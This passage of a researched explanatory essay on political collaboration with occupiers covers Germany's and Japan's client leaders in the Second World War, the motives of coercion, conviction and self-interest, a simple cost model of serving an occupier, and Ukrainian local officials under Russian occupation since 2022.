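Quisling's lack of popular support also made him reliable to the Germans, because he had nobody else to turn to. A popular leader can change sides and take the army and civil service with him. Conquerors may prefer an obedient population or a loyal leader, depending on the alternatives, as two other cases show.

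Anton Mussert led the Dutch National Socialist Movement, which won almost 8 per cent of the vote in the provincial elections of 1935 and about 4 per cent in the parliamentary election of 1937. He had more voters than Quisling, and his party had about 100,000 members at its wartime peak, yet Germany never let him form a government. Seyss-Inquart could already govern through the secretaries-general and a working civil service. Mussert also wanted a Greater Netherlands with its own place in a league of Germanic peoples, while the SS hoped to absorb the Dutch into the Reich and favoured his rivals. In December 1942, Hitler allowed him to call himself "Leader of the Dutch People", but he could still only advise. Many of his followers became mayors.

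In Hungary, Ferenc Szálasi's Arrow Cross party won about 15 per cent of the vote in 1939, but Germany did not put Szálasi in power when it occupied the country in March 1944. The regent and head of state, Miklós Horthy, stayed in office and appointed a pro-German cabinet, and the army and civil service kept obeying orders. On 15 October, with Soviet troops already in the country, Horthy announced on the radio that he was seeking an armistice. German commandos had seized his son that morning. The next day, Horthy withdrew the announcement and appointed Szálasi prime minister.

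By then Germany's alternatives had worsened. In the example's terms, the reluctant government was about to withhold everything, and Germany was so short of troops that direct rule might have used up 80 and left only 20. A believer who delivered 30 had therefore become the best choice. The lawful head of state had also signed Szálasi's appointment, whereas Haakon had refused to appoint Quisling. Many soldiers deserted, but much of the army fought on under Szálasi, and his government handed tens of thousands of Jews to the Germans for forced labour. Soviet forces surrounded Budapest at the end of December and had driven the Germans out of Hungary by April 1945.

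## Why did leaders in Asia cooperate with Japan?

Most of the territory Japan took in 1941–42 had belonged to Britain, the Netherlands or the United States, so a local politician who worked with the Japanese was often exchanging one foreign ruler for another. Pétain and Quisling, by contrast, came from states that had been independent until Germany attacked. China was independent, but its factions had fought each other for much of the previous thirty years, and Japan could support one against the rest. Roshwald points out in *Initial Choices and Conditions* that Thailand was the only country wholly under Japanese control that had been fully independent before the war.

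| Country | Who ruled before | Leader under Japan | At war with Britain and the United States from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | Its own government | Phibun, already prime minister | January 1942 |
| China (Nanjing) | Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists | Wang Jingwei, from March 1940 | January 1943 |
| Burma | Britain | Ba Maw, nominally independent from August 1943 | August 1943 |
| Philippines | The United States, with an elected local government | José Laurel, nominally independent from October 1943 | September 1944 |

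### Cooperation in the county towns

Japan attacked Shanghai in August 1937. On 13 December it took the capital, Nanjing, where its soldiers massacred prisoners and civilians. Chiang's government withdrew up the Yangtze. People with money went with it or took refuge in Shanghai's foreign settlements.

Cooperation in France started with the head of the government, but around Shanghai it started in the county towns, according to the Canadian historian Timothy Brook (2008) in *Collaboration in the History of Wartime East Asia*. Japanese civilian agents followed the army into these towns and looked for local people who would form committees to run them. The committees first had to find food for towns that the army had just wrecked, get goods moving again and keep order.

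Local leaders who cooperated also needed money. Townspeople who had no say in the new arrangements paid whatever taxes they could not evade. *Opium and Collaboration in Central China, 1938–1940* (Brook 2000) examines another source of revenue, opium, under the Reformed Government, a client regime that Japan set up in Nanjing in 1938. A committee that fed and policed a town kept its neighbours alive, but it also spared the Japanese army that work.

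Most of the county collaborators had never been to Japan, although Chinese historians have often explained collaboration by personal ties to the country. Some collaborators did have such ties. The head of Nanjing's new city government, for example, had a law degree from Tokyo. But the city's previous mayor had also studied in Japan, and he fled west with Chiang.

It is also hard to tell what these leaders believed. In January 1939 a Shanghai residents' association, writing to the city's collaborationist government about a local administrative matter, praised the "committed and benevolent Japanese" for their deep love of China. Brook reads this as the language people had to use to get a request heard. Turnover on the committees was high, which suggests that many members found the work harder or less rewarding than they had expected.

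Brook's evidence comes from one region after an exceptionally violent invasion, so it may not hold for the rest of occupied China. But it shows that many of these decisions had little to do with national sovereignty, because the state had left and the people who remained still needed rice.

### Wang Jingwei's case for peace

Wang Jingwei's cooperation with Japan was a greater betrayal than a county committee's, because he had been a nationalist hero since 1910, when he tried to assassinate China's prince regent. He drafted the last will of Sun Yat-sen, the founder of the republic, and in 1925 became the first head of the Nationalist government. Chiang Kai-shek, who controlled the army, soon pushed him aside. By 1938 Wang was deputy leader of the Nationalist Party but had little to do.

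Wanting peace was not in itself disloyal. In December 1937 Wang chaired a meeting that agreed to negotiate on terms Japan had sent through the German ambassador, and Chiang approved the decision. Then Nanjing fell and Japan raised its demands. Chiang refused them, and in January 1938 the Japanese prime minister, Konoe Fumimaro, announced that Japan would never negotiate with him. Japanese officers and some of Chiang's own officials then looked for someone else to lead the talks.

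Wang opposed the war partly on humanitarian grounds. In June 1938 the Chinese army broke a dike on the Yellow River to slow the Japanese. According to *Poetry, History, Memory* (Yang 2023), a study of Wang's life and poems, the flood and the famine and disease that followed killed as many as 900,000 people. Japan still took Wuhan that October. In November a fire at Changsha, another result of the scorched-earth policy, killed almost 30,000. Wang argued that a resistance that destroyed its own people would lose their support, and that a prosperous city was worth preserving even under occupation.

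Wang and his circle also thought China would lose. They expected Japan's terms to get worse with every defeat and believed that a long war would benefit the communists. Wang doubted that Britain and America, as imperial powers themselves, would fight another imperial power for China's sake. This forecast looked reasonable until Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941.

Ambition mattered too. Wang's wife told the governor of Yunnan that her husband was "only an empty suit in Chongqing", Chiang's wartime capital. Wang hesitated for weeks, and according to Yang, his wife seems to have made the final decision.

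Wang flew out on 18 December 1938 and went on to Hanoi. Under the secret agreement, Japan would withdraw its army within two years of peace, and China would recognise Manchukuo. Wang was to negotiate as a private person, not to form a rival government. But on 22 December Konoe published Japan's terms without mentioning withdrawal. Wang publicly supported negotiations anyway, and the party expelled him.

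Wang could still have left politics. Chiang's government suggested that he go to Europe and sent an envoy to Hanoi with passports. Then, on 21 March 1939, Chiang's agents broke into Wang's house and shot his secretary and protégé, Zeng Zhongming, probably by mistake. Wang responded by publishing details of the 1937 peace discussions, which embarrassed Chiang and made a reconciliation almost impossible. In May he sailed to Shanghai, where he began negotiating to form a government.

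### The terms of 1940

Wang had very little to bargain with. He had given up his office, and the governor of Yunnan, whose troops he had expected to support him, stayed loyal to Chiang. Japan still hoped for a deal with Chiang and was saving its best terms for that. It postponed the founding of Wang's government in March 1940 to pursue a contact in Hong Kong, who turned out to be one of Chiang's secret agents.

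Inukai Takeru, a Japanese politician who took part in the talks and sympathised with Wang, later rated the terms on a scale where Wang needed 60 points to avoid being a traitor. He gave Tokyo's first draft 30 points at best, and gave 57 or 58 to the final agreement of December 1939. When one of Wang's advisers warned him that Japan meant to carve up China, Wang wept and said that by signing he could at most sell himself.

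*The Consul General at Shanghai (Gauss) to the Secretary of State* reports that on 16 January 1940 Wang Jingwei telegraphed Chiang Kai-shek that the terms would preserve China's independence and freedom. Six days later, a Hong Kong newspaper printed Japan's much harsher draft. Two of Wang's negotiators had copied it and taken it with them when they deserted him. Readers mistook the draft for the signed agreement.

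Wang's government opened in Nanjing on 30 March 1940, but Japan recognised it only in November, when the two governments signed a treaty. *JAP.-NANKING TREATY* (1940), a report in New Zealand's Greymouth Evening Star, summarised the terms. Japanese troops would stay in North China and Inner Mongolia indefinitely, and in other areas for at least two years after peace. (Yang gives two years as the limit for withdrawal from those other areas.) The Japanese navy would have bases, and Nanjing would compensate Japanese nationals for their war losses. In a declaration signed the same day, Japan, Manchukuo and Nanjing promised to respect one another's sovereignty and territory, according to the U.S. State Department's *Joint Declaration* (1940). With this promise, Wang accepted the loss of China's north-east to Manchukuo.

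Wang Jingwei's government later gained some authority. It issued its own currency from 1941, and in 1943, after declaring war on Britain and the United States, it took over Shanghai's foreign settlements, which Chinese nationalists had long wanted back. *Contextualizing the Wang Jingwei Regime* (Taylor, 2020) reports that it claimed up to 900,000 soldiers by 1945. They fought mainly against communist guerrillas in the countryside, not against Chiang. But Japanese advisers sat in the ministries, and a separate commission ran North China almost independently of Nanjing.

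Wang clearly had a sovereign Chinese state to betray, and it was still fighting Japan. He claimed that his own government was that state. He called its founding a "return to the capital", used the Nationalist flag, and at first left the presidency to Lin Sen, who was in Chongqing and did not intend to join him. Until 1943, the Japanese made Wang fly a yellow pennant with the words "peace, anticommunism, nation-building" above or below the flag.

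Brook finds that Chinese collaborators generally wanted to replace Chiang, and that few took Japan's talk of Asian brotherhood seriously. But he considers the conflict a civil war only in a weak sense, since the Nationalists and the communists both resisted Japan. They were the two strongest Chinese parties, and both opposed Wang.

### Quezon's instructions and Laurel's presidency

The Philippines had been an American colony since 1898. It had an elected government under President Manuel Quezon, and the United States had promised it independence in July 1946. A Japanese offer of independence was therefore worth less to Filipinos than to most colonial subjects.

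Quezon left Manila for the island fortress of Corregidor on 24 December 1941 and later formed a government in exile in Washington. He told several senior officials to stay and protect the population as best they could. Men who stayed recalled that the only thing General Douglas MacArthur, the American commander, forbade was swearing allegiance to Japan. The instructions were oral, and much of the evidence comes from people who later had to defend their conduct. But Quezon himself wrote to MacArthur in January 1942 that the officials who had joined the Japanese-sponsored administration were not quislings.

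In February Quezon went further and asked President Roosevelt for immediate independence, so that the Philippines could declare itself neutral and ask both armies to leave. Roosevelt refused. Quezon was loyal to the United States, but he did not assume that Filipino and American interests were the same.

The instructions left much to each official's judgment. José Abad Santos, the chief justice, refused to cooperate, and the Japanese shot him in May 1942. José Laurel, a former Supreme Court judge with a son at a Japanese military academy, became commissioner of justice and then of the interior. In June 1943 a gunman, probably a guerrilla, shot and badly wounded him on a Manila golf course. He recovered and became president of the new republic that October.

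Laurel signed an alliance with Japan on the day he took office, but he put off declaring war for eleven months, telling the Japanese that Filipinos would not support a war against the United States. After American aircraft bombed Manila in September 1944, he proclaimed only that a state of war existed, and he refused to conscript Filipinos to fight.

Laurel's refusals did Japan little harm. Japan was already using the islands as a base, and an army conscripted by his government might well have turned its weapons on the Japanese, since many thousands of Filipinos had already joined the guerrillas. Laurel also could not stop Japan from raising a Filipino force itself. In December 1944 it helped his more radical rivals launch the Makapili, several thousand volunteers who fought beside the Japanese and pointed out suspected guerrillas to them.

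### Why Burma's army changed sides

Britain had completed its conquest of Burma in 1885 and by 1941 had given Burmese nationalists no date for independence. That year, Churchill refused to promise the Burmese prime minister, U Saw, that Burma would become a self-governing dominion after the war. Ba Maw, who had been prime minister from 1937 to 1939, was in a British prison for opposing Burma's part in the war.

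Aung San, a student leader in his twenties, secretly left Burma in August 1940 to look for foreign help, possibly from the Chinese communists. Japanese agents found him in Amoy and took him to Tokyo. In 1941 the Japanese trained him and his companions, later known as the Thirty Comrades, on the island of Hainan. The Comrades raised the Burma Independence Army in Bangkok that December and marched into Burma with the Japanese.

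Aung San wanted Japanese weapons to fight Britain, which ruled Burma. Ba Maw also put independence first, but the idea of a united Asia appealed to him more than it did to Aung San. Burma had no independent government for them to overthrow, so a Burmese who fought the British could reasonably call it resistance. Many Karens, a minority who had often served in the colonial army, stayed loyal to Britain. In 1942, soldiers of Aung San's independence army massacred Karen villagers, who saw them as the invader's helpers.

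Japan soon disappointed its Burmese allies. It put Burma under military administration, disbanded the independence army in July 1942 and replaced it with a smaller force under Aung San. Burma became independent in August 1943, with Ba Maw as head of state and Aung San as defence minister, and declared war on Britain and the United States the same day. But Japanese officers still ignored Burmese ministers, and Ba Maw's government recruited labourers for the railway to Thailand. Tens of thousands of Asian workers died building it.

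In August 1944, after Japan's offensive into India failed, Aung San secretly formed an anti-fascist league with the Burmese communists. On 17 March 1945 his army paraded through Rangoon, supposedly on its way to fight the British, but on 27 March it attacked the Japanese.

The timing of Aung San's change of sides suggests calculation, because British troops had already reached Mandalay. When General William Slim told him in May that he had come over only because Britain was winning, Aung San replied that it would not have been much use coming otherwise. But the change was consistent with his original aim of independence. Japan could no longer give Burma independence, and an army that had helped to expel the Japanese would be in a better position to demand it from the British. Ba Maw, who had no army to bring over to the British, retreated with the Japanese and ended the war in Japan.

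### Thailand's two policies

Phibun Songkhram, Thailand's prime minister, was an army officer who had helped overthrow the absolute monarchy in 1932. After the fall of France, he attacked French Indochina to recover lost territory, and Japan's mediation won him some border provinces. But he didn't want to depend on Japan, and during 1941 he repeatedly asked Britain and the United States for a security guarantee. Britain was overstretched, and the Americans did not trust him.

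Phibun had arranged to be away from Bangkok when Japan demanded passage for its troops on the night of 7 December. The Thai army followed its standing orders and fought for several hours. Phibun then came back and agreed to let the Japanese through, on condition that Thailand kept its army and formal sovereignty. Three days later, after Japanese aircraft sank two British warships off Malaya, he decided to accept a full alliance that came with a promise of British territory. In January 1942 he declared war on Britain and the United States.

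Phibun's civilian rival, Pridi Banomyong, was more sympathetic to Britain. Phibun moved him out of the cabinet and onto the council of regents, which acted for a king still at school in Switzerland. The post had little power, but it gave Pridi rank and some protection, and he used it to build a secret resistance inside the country. Thais abroad had already started the Free Thai movement. Their leader in Washington, the ambassador Seni Pramoj, refused to deliver Thailand's declaration of war, and the American government ignored it.

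As Japan's defeats mounted, the assembly forced Phibun from office in July 1944. The next prime minister publicly maintained the alliance with Japan while Pridi's network, which by then included the chief of police, received Allied agents. Pridi planned an uprising, but the Allies asked him to wait, and Japan surrendered first. On 16 August 1945, Pridi, as regent, proclaimed the declaration of war void.

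In Thailand, two rivals, Phibun and Pridi, ran opposing policies toward Japan. Together these resembled the double game that Vichy's defenders claimed Pétain had played, but neither man had planned the combination. Phibun's concessions preserved a Thai state, and Pridi was able to use its offices against Japan. Unlike Ba Maw, Phibun could not argue that a colonial power had left him no country to defend. He also went well beyond letting Japanese troops through, joining the war in return for land.

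### Does collaboration require a country to betray?

If collaboration means betraying an existing sovereign state, Wang and Phibun fit the definition best, and Ba Maw and Aung San barely fit it. Laurel falls in between, because he had held office under a constitution that still recognised American sovereignty. Treason charges, which depend on this kind of betrayal, were harder to bring against people whose lawful ruler was also a foreign power.

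But it made no difference to the Burmese labourer sent to the railway that Ba Maw had not betrayed a Burmese state. A definition based on what a government does for a conqueror includes all four leaders and leaves open how much blame they deserve. It also fits Brook's suggestion that historians look at the harm or good people did through their dealings with the Japanese before judging them.

Chinese has no exact equivalent of "collaboration". People who worked with the Japanese called it *hezuo*, "working together", which implies equal partners, while their enemies called them *hanjian*, traitors to the Han Chinese. Hoffmann's idea of state collaboration also fits Burma poorly, because it describes officials trying to protect the interests of an existing state. Aung San was trying to create a state, and he was willing to accept help from whichever empire was less able to prevent it.

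## Coercion, conviction or self-interest: what moved leaders?

Few collaborators explained themselves as frankly as Aung San did to General Slim. Most gave their reasons only after the war, often while on trial, so historians have to work out their motives mainly from what they did.

Leaders moved by coercion, conviction or self-interest should behave differently. A coerced leader should become less helpful when the threat weakens, and other people facing the same threat should mostly give in too. A convinced leader should volunteer before anyone threatens him and carry on when his side is losing. A self-interested leader should help the conqueror while it seems likely to stay and distance himself when it doesn't. One person can have all three motives. Wang Jingwei wanted to end the war, expected China to lose it, and resented having nothing to do in Chongqing.

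### Hácha and Horthy

Emil Hácha's case is as close to pure coercion as any leader's. He was a 66-year-old judge who had become president of Czecho-Slovakia in November 1938, after the Munich agreement gave its fortified borderlands to Germany. On 14 March 1939, Slovakia declared independence under German pressure, and Hácha took a train to Berlin to find out what Hitler intended for the rest of the country.

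Hitler kept Hácha waiting until after one in the morning. He then told him that the German army would march in at six, and that the Czechs could let it in and keep some autonomy, or resist and be crushed. Hermann Göring, who commanded the air force, threatened to bomb Prague. Hácha collapsed, and Hitler's doctor revived him with an injection. Hácha telephoned Prague to tell the army not to resist and, shortly before four, signed a declaration placing the fate of the Czech people in Hitler's hands. Göring admitted at Nuremberg that he had made the threat to speed matters up, but said he had never meant to carry it out.

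Hácha could not have prevented the invasion, since German troops had crossed the border near Ostrava the evening before. By signing, he spared the Czechs a hopeless battle and gave Germany an undamaged arms industry and an appearance of consent. Coercion that night explains why he signed, but not why he then served as president of the German protectorate for six years. He could have resigned early on at much less risk. The risk grew later. The Germans arrested his prime minister, Alois Eliáš, in September 1941 for his contacts with the Czech government in exile, and executed him the following June. Hácha became more submissive after the arrest.

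The order of events in Hungary helps to show what coercion achieved. In March 1944 Hitler summoned Miklós Horthy to a castle near Salzburg and told him that German troops were about to occupy his country. Horthy stayed in office, but by October he was secretly making terms with Moscow, with help from his son, also called Miklós. On the morning of 15 October the son went to meet men he believed to be envoys of the Yugoslav partisans. SS commandos under Otto Skorzeny ambushed him and flew him out of the country.

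Horthy knew about the kidnapping when he met the German envoy around midday, and he went ahead with the armistice announcement anyway. The plan failed because pro-German officers in his army did not pass on his orders. The next morning German troops took the castle in Budapest where he lived. He signed his own abdication and Szálasi's appointment only then, as a prisoner, after the Germans promised that his son would come back. The Germans kept the son in concentration camps until the end of the war. Horthy later wrote that he had merely exchanged his signature for his son's life.

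So the hostage did not stop Horthy while he thought he still had an army. King Haakon also defied a serious threat. German aircraft bombed him after he refused to appoint Quisling, and he refused again that summer. But Haakon could retreat through a country that was still fighting, whereas Hácha was in Hitler's chancellery with no army he could usefully call on. Threats work best on leaders who have no army or refuge to fall back on. They tend to produce a specific act, such as a signature or a ceasefire, and usually aren't enough to explain years of active administration.

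### Did loyalty to Pétain create collaborators?

Conviction is harder to isolate, because people with strong political beliefs also differ from their neighbours in class, religion and much else. *Heroes and Villains* (Cagé, Dagorret and colleagues, 2020) uses a tie to Pétain that some French people had for non-political reasons, which was service under him at the battle of Verdun in 1916. The French army rotated its regiments through the battle, in a system it called the *noria*, so that none had to stay too long. Pétain commanded there directly from 26 February to 1 May, and other generals took over after his promotion. Which regiments served under him depended on the timing of the rotation, not on the politics of the towns their men came from.

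Each regiment recruited from a home area, so the economists could compare towns whose regiment had served at Verdun under Pétain with towns whose regiment had not. The two groups of towns had been similar before the First World War, including in how they voted in 1914. The economists counted collaborators in each group using a list of 95,314 names, dating from 1944–45 and associated with French military intelligence. The list covers members of fascist parties, volunteers for German forces, paramilitaries and economic collaborators.

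Of the 153 regiments that went through Verdun, 92 had served under Pétain. The working paper found that the "Pétain" towns produced around 7 to 10 per cent more collaborators. The version published in 2023 reports a similar result, 7 to 9 per cent more per head than otherwise similar towns in the same department. The published article also converts its estimate into 0.6 extra collaborators per municipality, on an average of 2.42, which is a difference of about 25 per cent rather than 7. The smaller percentages come from a model of the logarithm of collaborators per head, and they need not match a gap in raw numbers because a few large cities can dominate an average. Even so, the size of the effect seems less certain than the steady figure of 7 per cent suggests.

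Other comparisons support a link with Pétain himself. Towns whose regiments had served under him before or after Verdun had no significant excess of collaborators. Nor did those whose regiments reached Verdun after he left, fought in other famous battles such as the Marne, or served under Ferdinand Foch, France's other great commander. Death rates under Pétain at Verdun were similar to those elsewhere on the Western Front, so the trauma of combat is an unlikely cause. The Pétain towns also moved to the right politically. By 1919 the left's vote share was 11 per cent lower there, and in 1936 they swung further to the right between the two rounds of the election, after Pétain had given a newspaper interview attacking the left.

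#### The quarrel over the data

French historians objected to both halves of the comparison, and the statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) set out the dispute in a blog post also titled *Heroes and villains*. By 1916, heavy losses had mixed up the regiments. Of the infantrymen who had enlisted through Châteauroux in 1914 and died by the end of 1916, the historians found that only 10 per cent were in the town's own 90th regiment when they died. They also doubted the list of collaborators. Its origins are obscure, and it has 9,403 names for Doriot's party, which had perhaps 40,000 to 50,000 members.

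The economists answered that mixing the regiments would make them underestimate the true effect. If half the men from a "Pétain" town never served under him, the difference between the towns should shrink. Gelman explains that this holds on average if the mixing had nothing to do with later collaboration. But a smaller difference is harder to tell from chance, and other differences between regions can more easily outweigh it. The two kinds of town also form large geographic blocks, so France's 35,000 municipalities amount to far fewer independent comparisons. Separately, the list is incomplete, and a town could have more names on it simply because investigators looked harder there. The sociologist David Weakliem, whom Gelman cites, finds only weak evidence that service under Pétain raised the number of collaborators.

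The voting results don't depend on the list and support the same conclusion, so some lasting political effect seems plausible. But that effect would account for only a small part of collaboration. If a town without the Pétain connection had 100 collaborators, a similar town with it would have had about 107. Also, the study is about followers, most of whom held no office.

Conviction was only part of the motive. Cagé and colleagues argue that men who had fought at Verdun shared their prestige with Pétain and would lose some of it if the country came to see him as a traitor, so standing by him protected their own reputations. They use this to explain why the Pétain towns kept supplying recruits for the Milice and the German army in 1943 and 1944, when Germany was losing. Conviction could also explain this persistence, as could the pay and exemption from the labour draft that the Milice offered.

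### Nationalists on both sides

*Nationalism, Collaboration, and Resistance* (Kocher, Lawrence and Monteiro, 2018) uses a case study of France to dispute the usual view that nationalist conviction pushes people towards resistance. Nearly everyone in French politics was a nationalist in 1940, including Pétain and de Gaulle, so nationalism cannot explain why most of the elite supported collaboration and a few people resisted. Nationalism can justify either choice because politicians attach it to other aims.

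Kocher and colleagues explain French collaboration by the international situation and domestic rivalry. The French right expected Germany to win the war, and collaboration gave it the chance to suppress and persecute the left, which it regarded as the nation's real enemy. A right-wing nationalist could therefore see working with Berlin as patriotic. Vichy's domestic programme fits this account well. So does its failure to fight on in 1940 or leave the German side later, since Kocher and colleagues point out that it could have done either.

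The pattern has important exceptions. Déat and Doriot came from the left, as did many of those who voted for Pétain in July 1940, and de Gaulle was a conservative Catholic officer. Hatred of the left made collaboration attractive to the right only because a German victory seemed likely. A nationalist who hated the left just as much but expected Britain to win could still refuse to collaborate.

### The price of a wrong forecast

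A simple model shows how much the forecast can matter. Suppose an official must serve the conqueror or refuse. Serving brings him 10 in pay, rank and influence if the conqueror's rule lasts. If it ends, his countrymen punish him and serving costs him 40. Refusing costs 5 in either case, perhaps because he loses his post. Let *p* be the probability, in his own judgment, that the conqueror's rule will last. On average he can then expect:

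serving: 10*p* − 40(1 − *p*) = 50*p* − 40

refusing: −5

Serving is the better choice if 50*p* − 40 is greater than −5, that is, if *p* is above 0.7. An official who puts the chance at 60 per cent should refuse. If the conqueror sends people who refuse to a prison camp, the value of refusing falls from −5 to −30. Serving is then the better choice whenever *p* is above 0.2, so the same official should serve.

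| Change to the example | Gain from serving if rule lasts | Cost of serving if rule ends | Cost of refusing | Serving pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 40 | 5 | 70% |
| Harsher treatment of refusal | 10 | 40 | 30 | 20% |
| Bigger reward for serving | 60 | 40 | 5 | 35% |
| Harsher punishment after liberation | 10 | 80 | 5 | 83% |

These numbers are invented, and real officials rarely had probabilities in mind. The model can also include coercion and conviction. If the penalty for refusing exceeds 40, the official serves even when he is certain that the conqueror will lose, which is roughly Hácha's position in Berlin. If he believes in the conqueror's cause and values helping it at 35, he serves whenever he sees any chance that it will last. *To Dictate the Peace* (Marcum 2015) similarly uses a principal-agent model that includes what occupied elites lose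 by complying to explain why some victors get what they want from an occupation and others fail.

The calculation for leaving office differs from the one for entering it. Suppose that after two years of service, the official would face a punishment of 30 after liberation even if he resigned today, and 40 if he stayed to the end. If he resigns, the conqueror will impose a penalty of 5, and he will face the further 30 if its rule ends. Staying is better for him as long as *p* is above 25 per cent. A man who would have needed a 70 per cent chance of German victory to take the job will therefore keep it until the chance falls below 25 per cent. If his countrymen promised to forgive everyone who changed sides, the threshold for staying would return to 70 per cent.

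The model therefore predicts that, in response to Germany's defeats, officials who could still clear their names would leave or change sides early, while those with the most to answer for would stay.

### What happened when the war turned?

Germany's prospects worsened sharply between November 1942, when the Allies landed in North Africa, and February 1943, when its army at Stalingrad surrendered. Admiral Darlan changed sides almost at once. He happened to be in Algiers visiting his sick son when the landings began, and two days later he ordered French forces there to stop fighting. He had offered Germany bases in Africa eighteen months earlier, but the Americans made him head of the French administration in North Africa, a post he held until a young royalist shot and killed him on Christmas Eve.

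Pierre Pucheu later tried to change sides too, with less success. As Vichy's interior minister in 1941–42, he had helped to repress the resistance. He reached Morocco in May 1943, expecting to fight for the Allies, but the French authorities there arrested him. He was tried in Algiers and shot by firing squad in March 1944. Laval and the other ministers who stayed at Vichy could see that changing sides no longer guaranteed their safety.

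Junior officials found it easier to change sides. François Mitterrand, the future French president, worked for a Vichy agency that helped former prisoners of war. He resigned in January 1943 and organised a resistance network among the same men, but also accepted a decoration from Pétain that year. Others hedged while they stayed in office. Zhou Fohai, Wang Jingwei's finance minister in Nanjing, was in secret contact with Chiang Kai-shek's intelligence chief by 1943 and kept his post until Japan surrendered.

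A split in the Slovak cabinet also fits the model. When part of the army rose against the Germans in August 1944, President Tiso stood by Germany. His defence minister, Ferdinand Čatloš, had been planning to go over to the Soviet side. He fled to the partisans within days, but they arrested him and sent him to Moscow.

Leaders' decisions to stop cooperating in 1943 are weaker evidence of self-interest than they seem, because the occupation became harsher as Germany's position worsened. The Danish cabinet resigned in August 1943 after Germany demanded a state of emergency and the death penalty for sabotage. Ministers who had put up with milder demands might have refused these on principle even if Germany had been winning. Leaders also had different opportunities to change sides. American troops were in Algiers when Darlan did so there, while the troops around Pétain were German.

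In August 1943, after Mussolini had fallen from power, Joseph Darnand, the head of the Milice, swore personal loyalty to Hitler and accepted a rank in the Waffen-SS. This looks like conviction, since he was tying himself to the losing side. But the resistance was killing his men, he needed weapons that only the Germans could supply, and he had left himself few other protectors. Conviction and a lack of alternatives can lead to much the same behavior, so it is hard to infer his motive from his actions alone.

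### Ukrainian officials since 2022

Most evidence about the war of 1939–45 comes from leaders important enough to leave records. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, hundreds of mayors, village heads and councillors had to choose whether to cooperate with an occupier, and journalists and human rights workers could interview many of them soon afterwards. Socor's *In Southern Ukraine, Russian Occupation Policy Takes Shape* reports that the mayors in the southern provinces of Kherson and Zaporizhzhia had won local elections in 2020 and were loyal to Ukraine. According to openDemocracy's *Ukraine's occupied towns are facing a tough choice*, they would implicitly recognise the occupation if they kept working, but might leave their towns close to collapse if they withdrew.

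For the first few weeks, many local leaders kept working but avoided the Russians. One village head in the Donetsk region left the administration building to the soldiers and worked from elsewhere, pumping water from wells and powering the hospital, shops and pharmacies with generators. When he could no longer do this without dealing with the occupiers, he told his staff that each had to choose for themselves, and left for Ukrainian-controlled territory.

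The Russians began to press officials systematically from the middle of March. *Become mayor or we will break your legs* (Petruniok, 2025), written for the Ukrainian human rights organisation ZMINA, examines 133 cases of persecution, about half of them in Kherson province. Violence featured in 47 of the 133. In more than 35 per cent of the cases, captors tried to persuade the official to cooperate while in detention, and Petruniok thinks the real share was higher. They usually asked officials to continue the same work under a Russian flag. One man in Kherson province said his captors beat him, showed him a sledgehammer, and threatened to break his shoulders one at a time unless he agreed to head the local occupation authority. He refused, telling them that he had sworn an oath, that voters had elected him, and that collaboration was a crime under Ukrainian law.

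Early in the war, ZN.UA's *The occupied local government under pressure from the aggressor* counted 53 abducted officials, 23 of them heads of communities. By November, an association of Ukrainian cities put the number of abducted mayors alone at 34, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Russian tactic for subduing Ukrainian towns* (2022). One of them, Ivan Fedorov of Melitopol, was freed after six days in exchange for nine Russian prisoners of war. Fedorov thought the Russians wanted people like him because they lacked the staff and experience to run a captured city, including basic services such as street cleaning.

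These cases show that many officials refused despite severe threats, but not how many gave in. Petruniok set out to document persecution and left out people under investigation for treason or collaboration, so those who served willingly hardly appear. Judging how common refusal was also requires looking at who took the jobs.

#### Who served?

The Russian investigative outlet Proekt collected information on 49 people who were running towns and districts for the occupiers in 2022. Meduza's *Who governs Ukrainian territories when Russians come* (2022) reports that only five had been a mayor or district head before, and all five had belonged to pro-Russian parties. In Chornobaivka, near Kherson, the director of the bus station took over within days after the Russians tried to detain the village head. In Kyrylivka, on the Azov coast, the Russians detained the head, Ivan Malieiev, for five days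 in April and again on 24 May, when he still had not agreed to work for them. Two days later they replaced him with a pro-Russian activist who had left for Moscow in 2017. Hornostaivka had five Russian-appointed heads between August 2022 and October 2023, including two Russian citizens and an electrician with convictions for murder and rape.

NGL.media's *Our traitors*, a Ukrainian investigation, is less reassuring. It found Ukrainian citizens heading more than a thousand local occupation bodies, almost 95 per cent of the total. Some were taxi drivers, masseurs or former convicts, but others had been village heads, councillors and civil servants. Rank may partly explain the difference. Russia seems to have failed to win over most elected mayors of larger places, but to have found enough people of lower rank to fill the posts. Staff in some education departments kept calculating teachers'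 salaries as they had before the war. Petruniok adds that the Russians later replaced local appointees with their own citizens where they could.

Political rivalry explains why some leaders served the occupier, much as Kocher and colleagues argue for France. *Civilian Collaboration and Reprisals Behind Ukraine's Front Lines* (2022), published on the research blog Political Violence at a Glance, describes Ukrainians using the occupation to pursue their own political aims. Volodymyr Saldo, a former mayor of Kherson, lost the city's 2020 mayoral election to Ihor Kolykhaiev. In April 2022, Russia put Saldo in charge of the whole province. Kolykhaiev had kept the city running under the Ukrainian flag until then, and the Russians detained him in June.

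An occupation gives a defeated politician like Saldo a chance to regain power he could not win back in elections. An elected mayor who collaborates only keeps the post he already has, on worse terms, and loses his voters' respect. In the model, the same job is therefore worth more to the defeated politician than to the mayor. This may be why torture often failed to make mayors collaborate while the offer of a post was enough to attract their rivals, although prior sympathy for Russia would produce the same pattern.

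#### Russia is here forever

Russian officers seem to have understood that forecasts mattered. Petruniok found that when they tried to persuade people, they mostly used stock phrases such as "Russia is here forever". Anyone in Kherson who served because they believed this badly misjudged *p*. Russia declared the province annexed in early October 2022, and Ukrainian troops retook the city on 11 November.

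Serving could be dangerous even while Russian rule lasted. The conflict monitor ACLED recorded more than 160 violent incidents against local officials in Ukraine in 2022, compared with 125 in the previous four years combined. Most of the deaths came from Russian attacks, but groups loyal to Ukraine also targeted officials they linked to the occupation. The model leaves out this danger. If it were included, officials would need to be more confident that the occupation would last before serving was in their interest.

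In the territory Russia still holds, by contrast, the incentives to collaborate have been growing. SCEEUS's *Occupation, Collaboration and Resistance in Ukraine*, a Swedish study from 2026, finds that Moscow now treats these areas as permanent parts of Russia. Since September 2025, residents without a Russian passport have faced deportation and the loss of health care, property and work. This makes Russian rule look more likely to last and increases the penalties for holding out against it. It also makes it harder for a village head to keep the water running while avoiding the soldiers. Friedrich (2024), in *They Came to 'Liberate' Us and Left Us with Nothing*, found that the longer an area stayed under occupation, the harder it became for its inhabitants to avoid doing anything that could count as collaboration.

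## Did staying in office protect the population?

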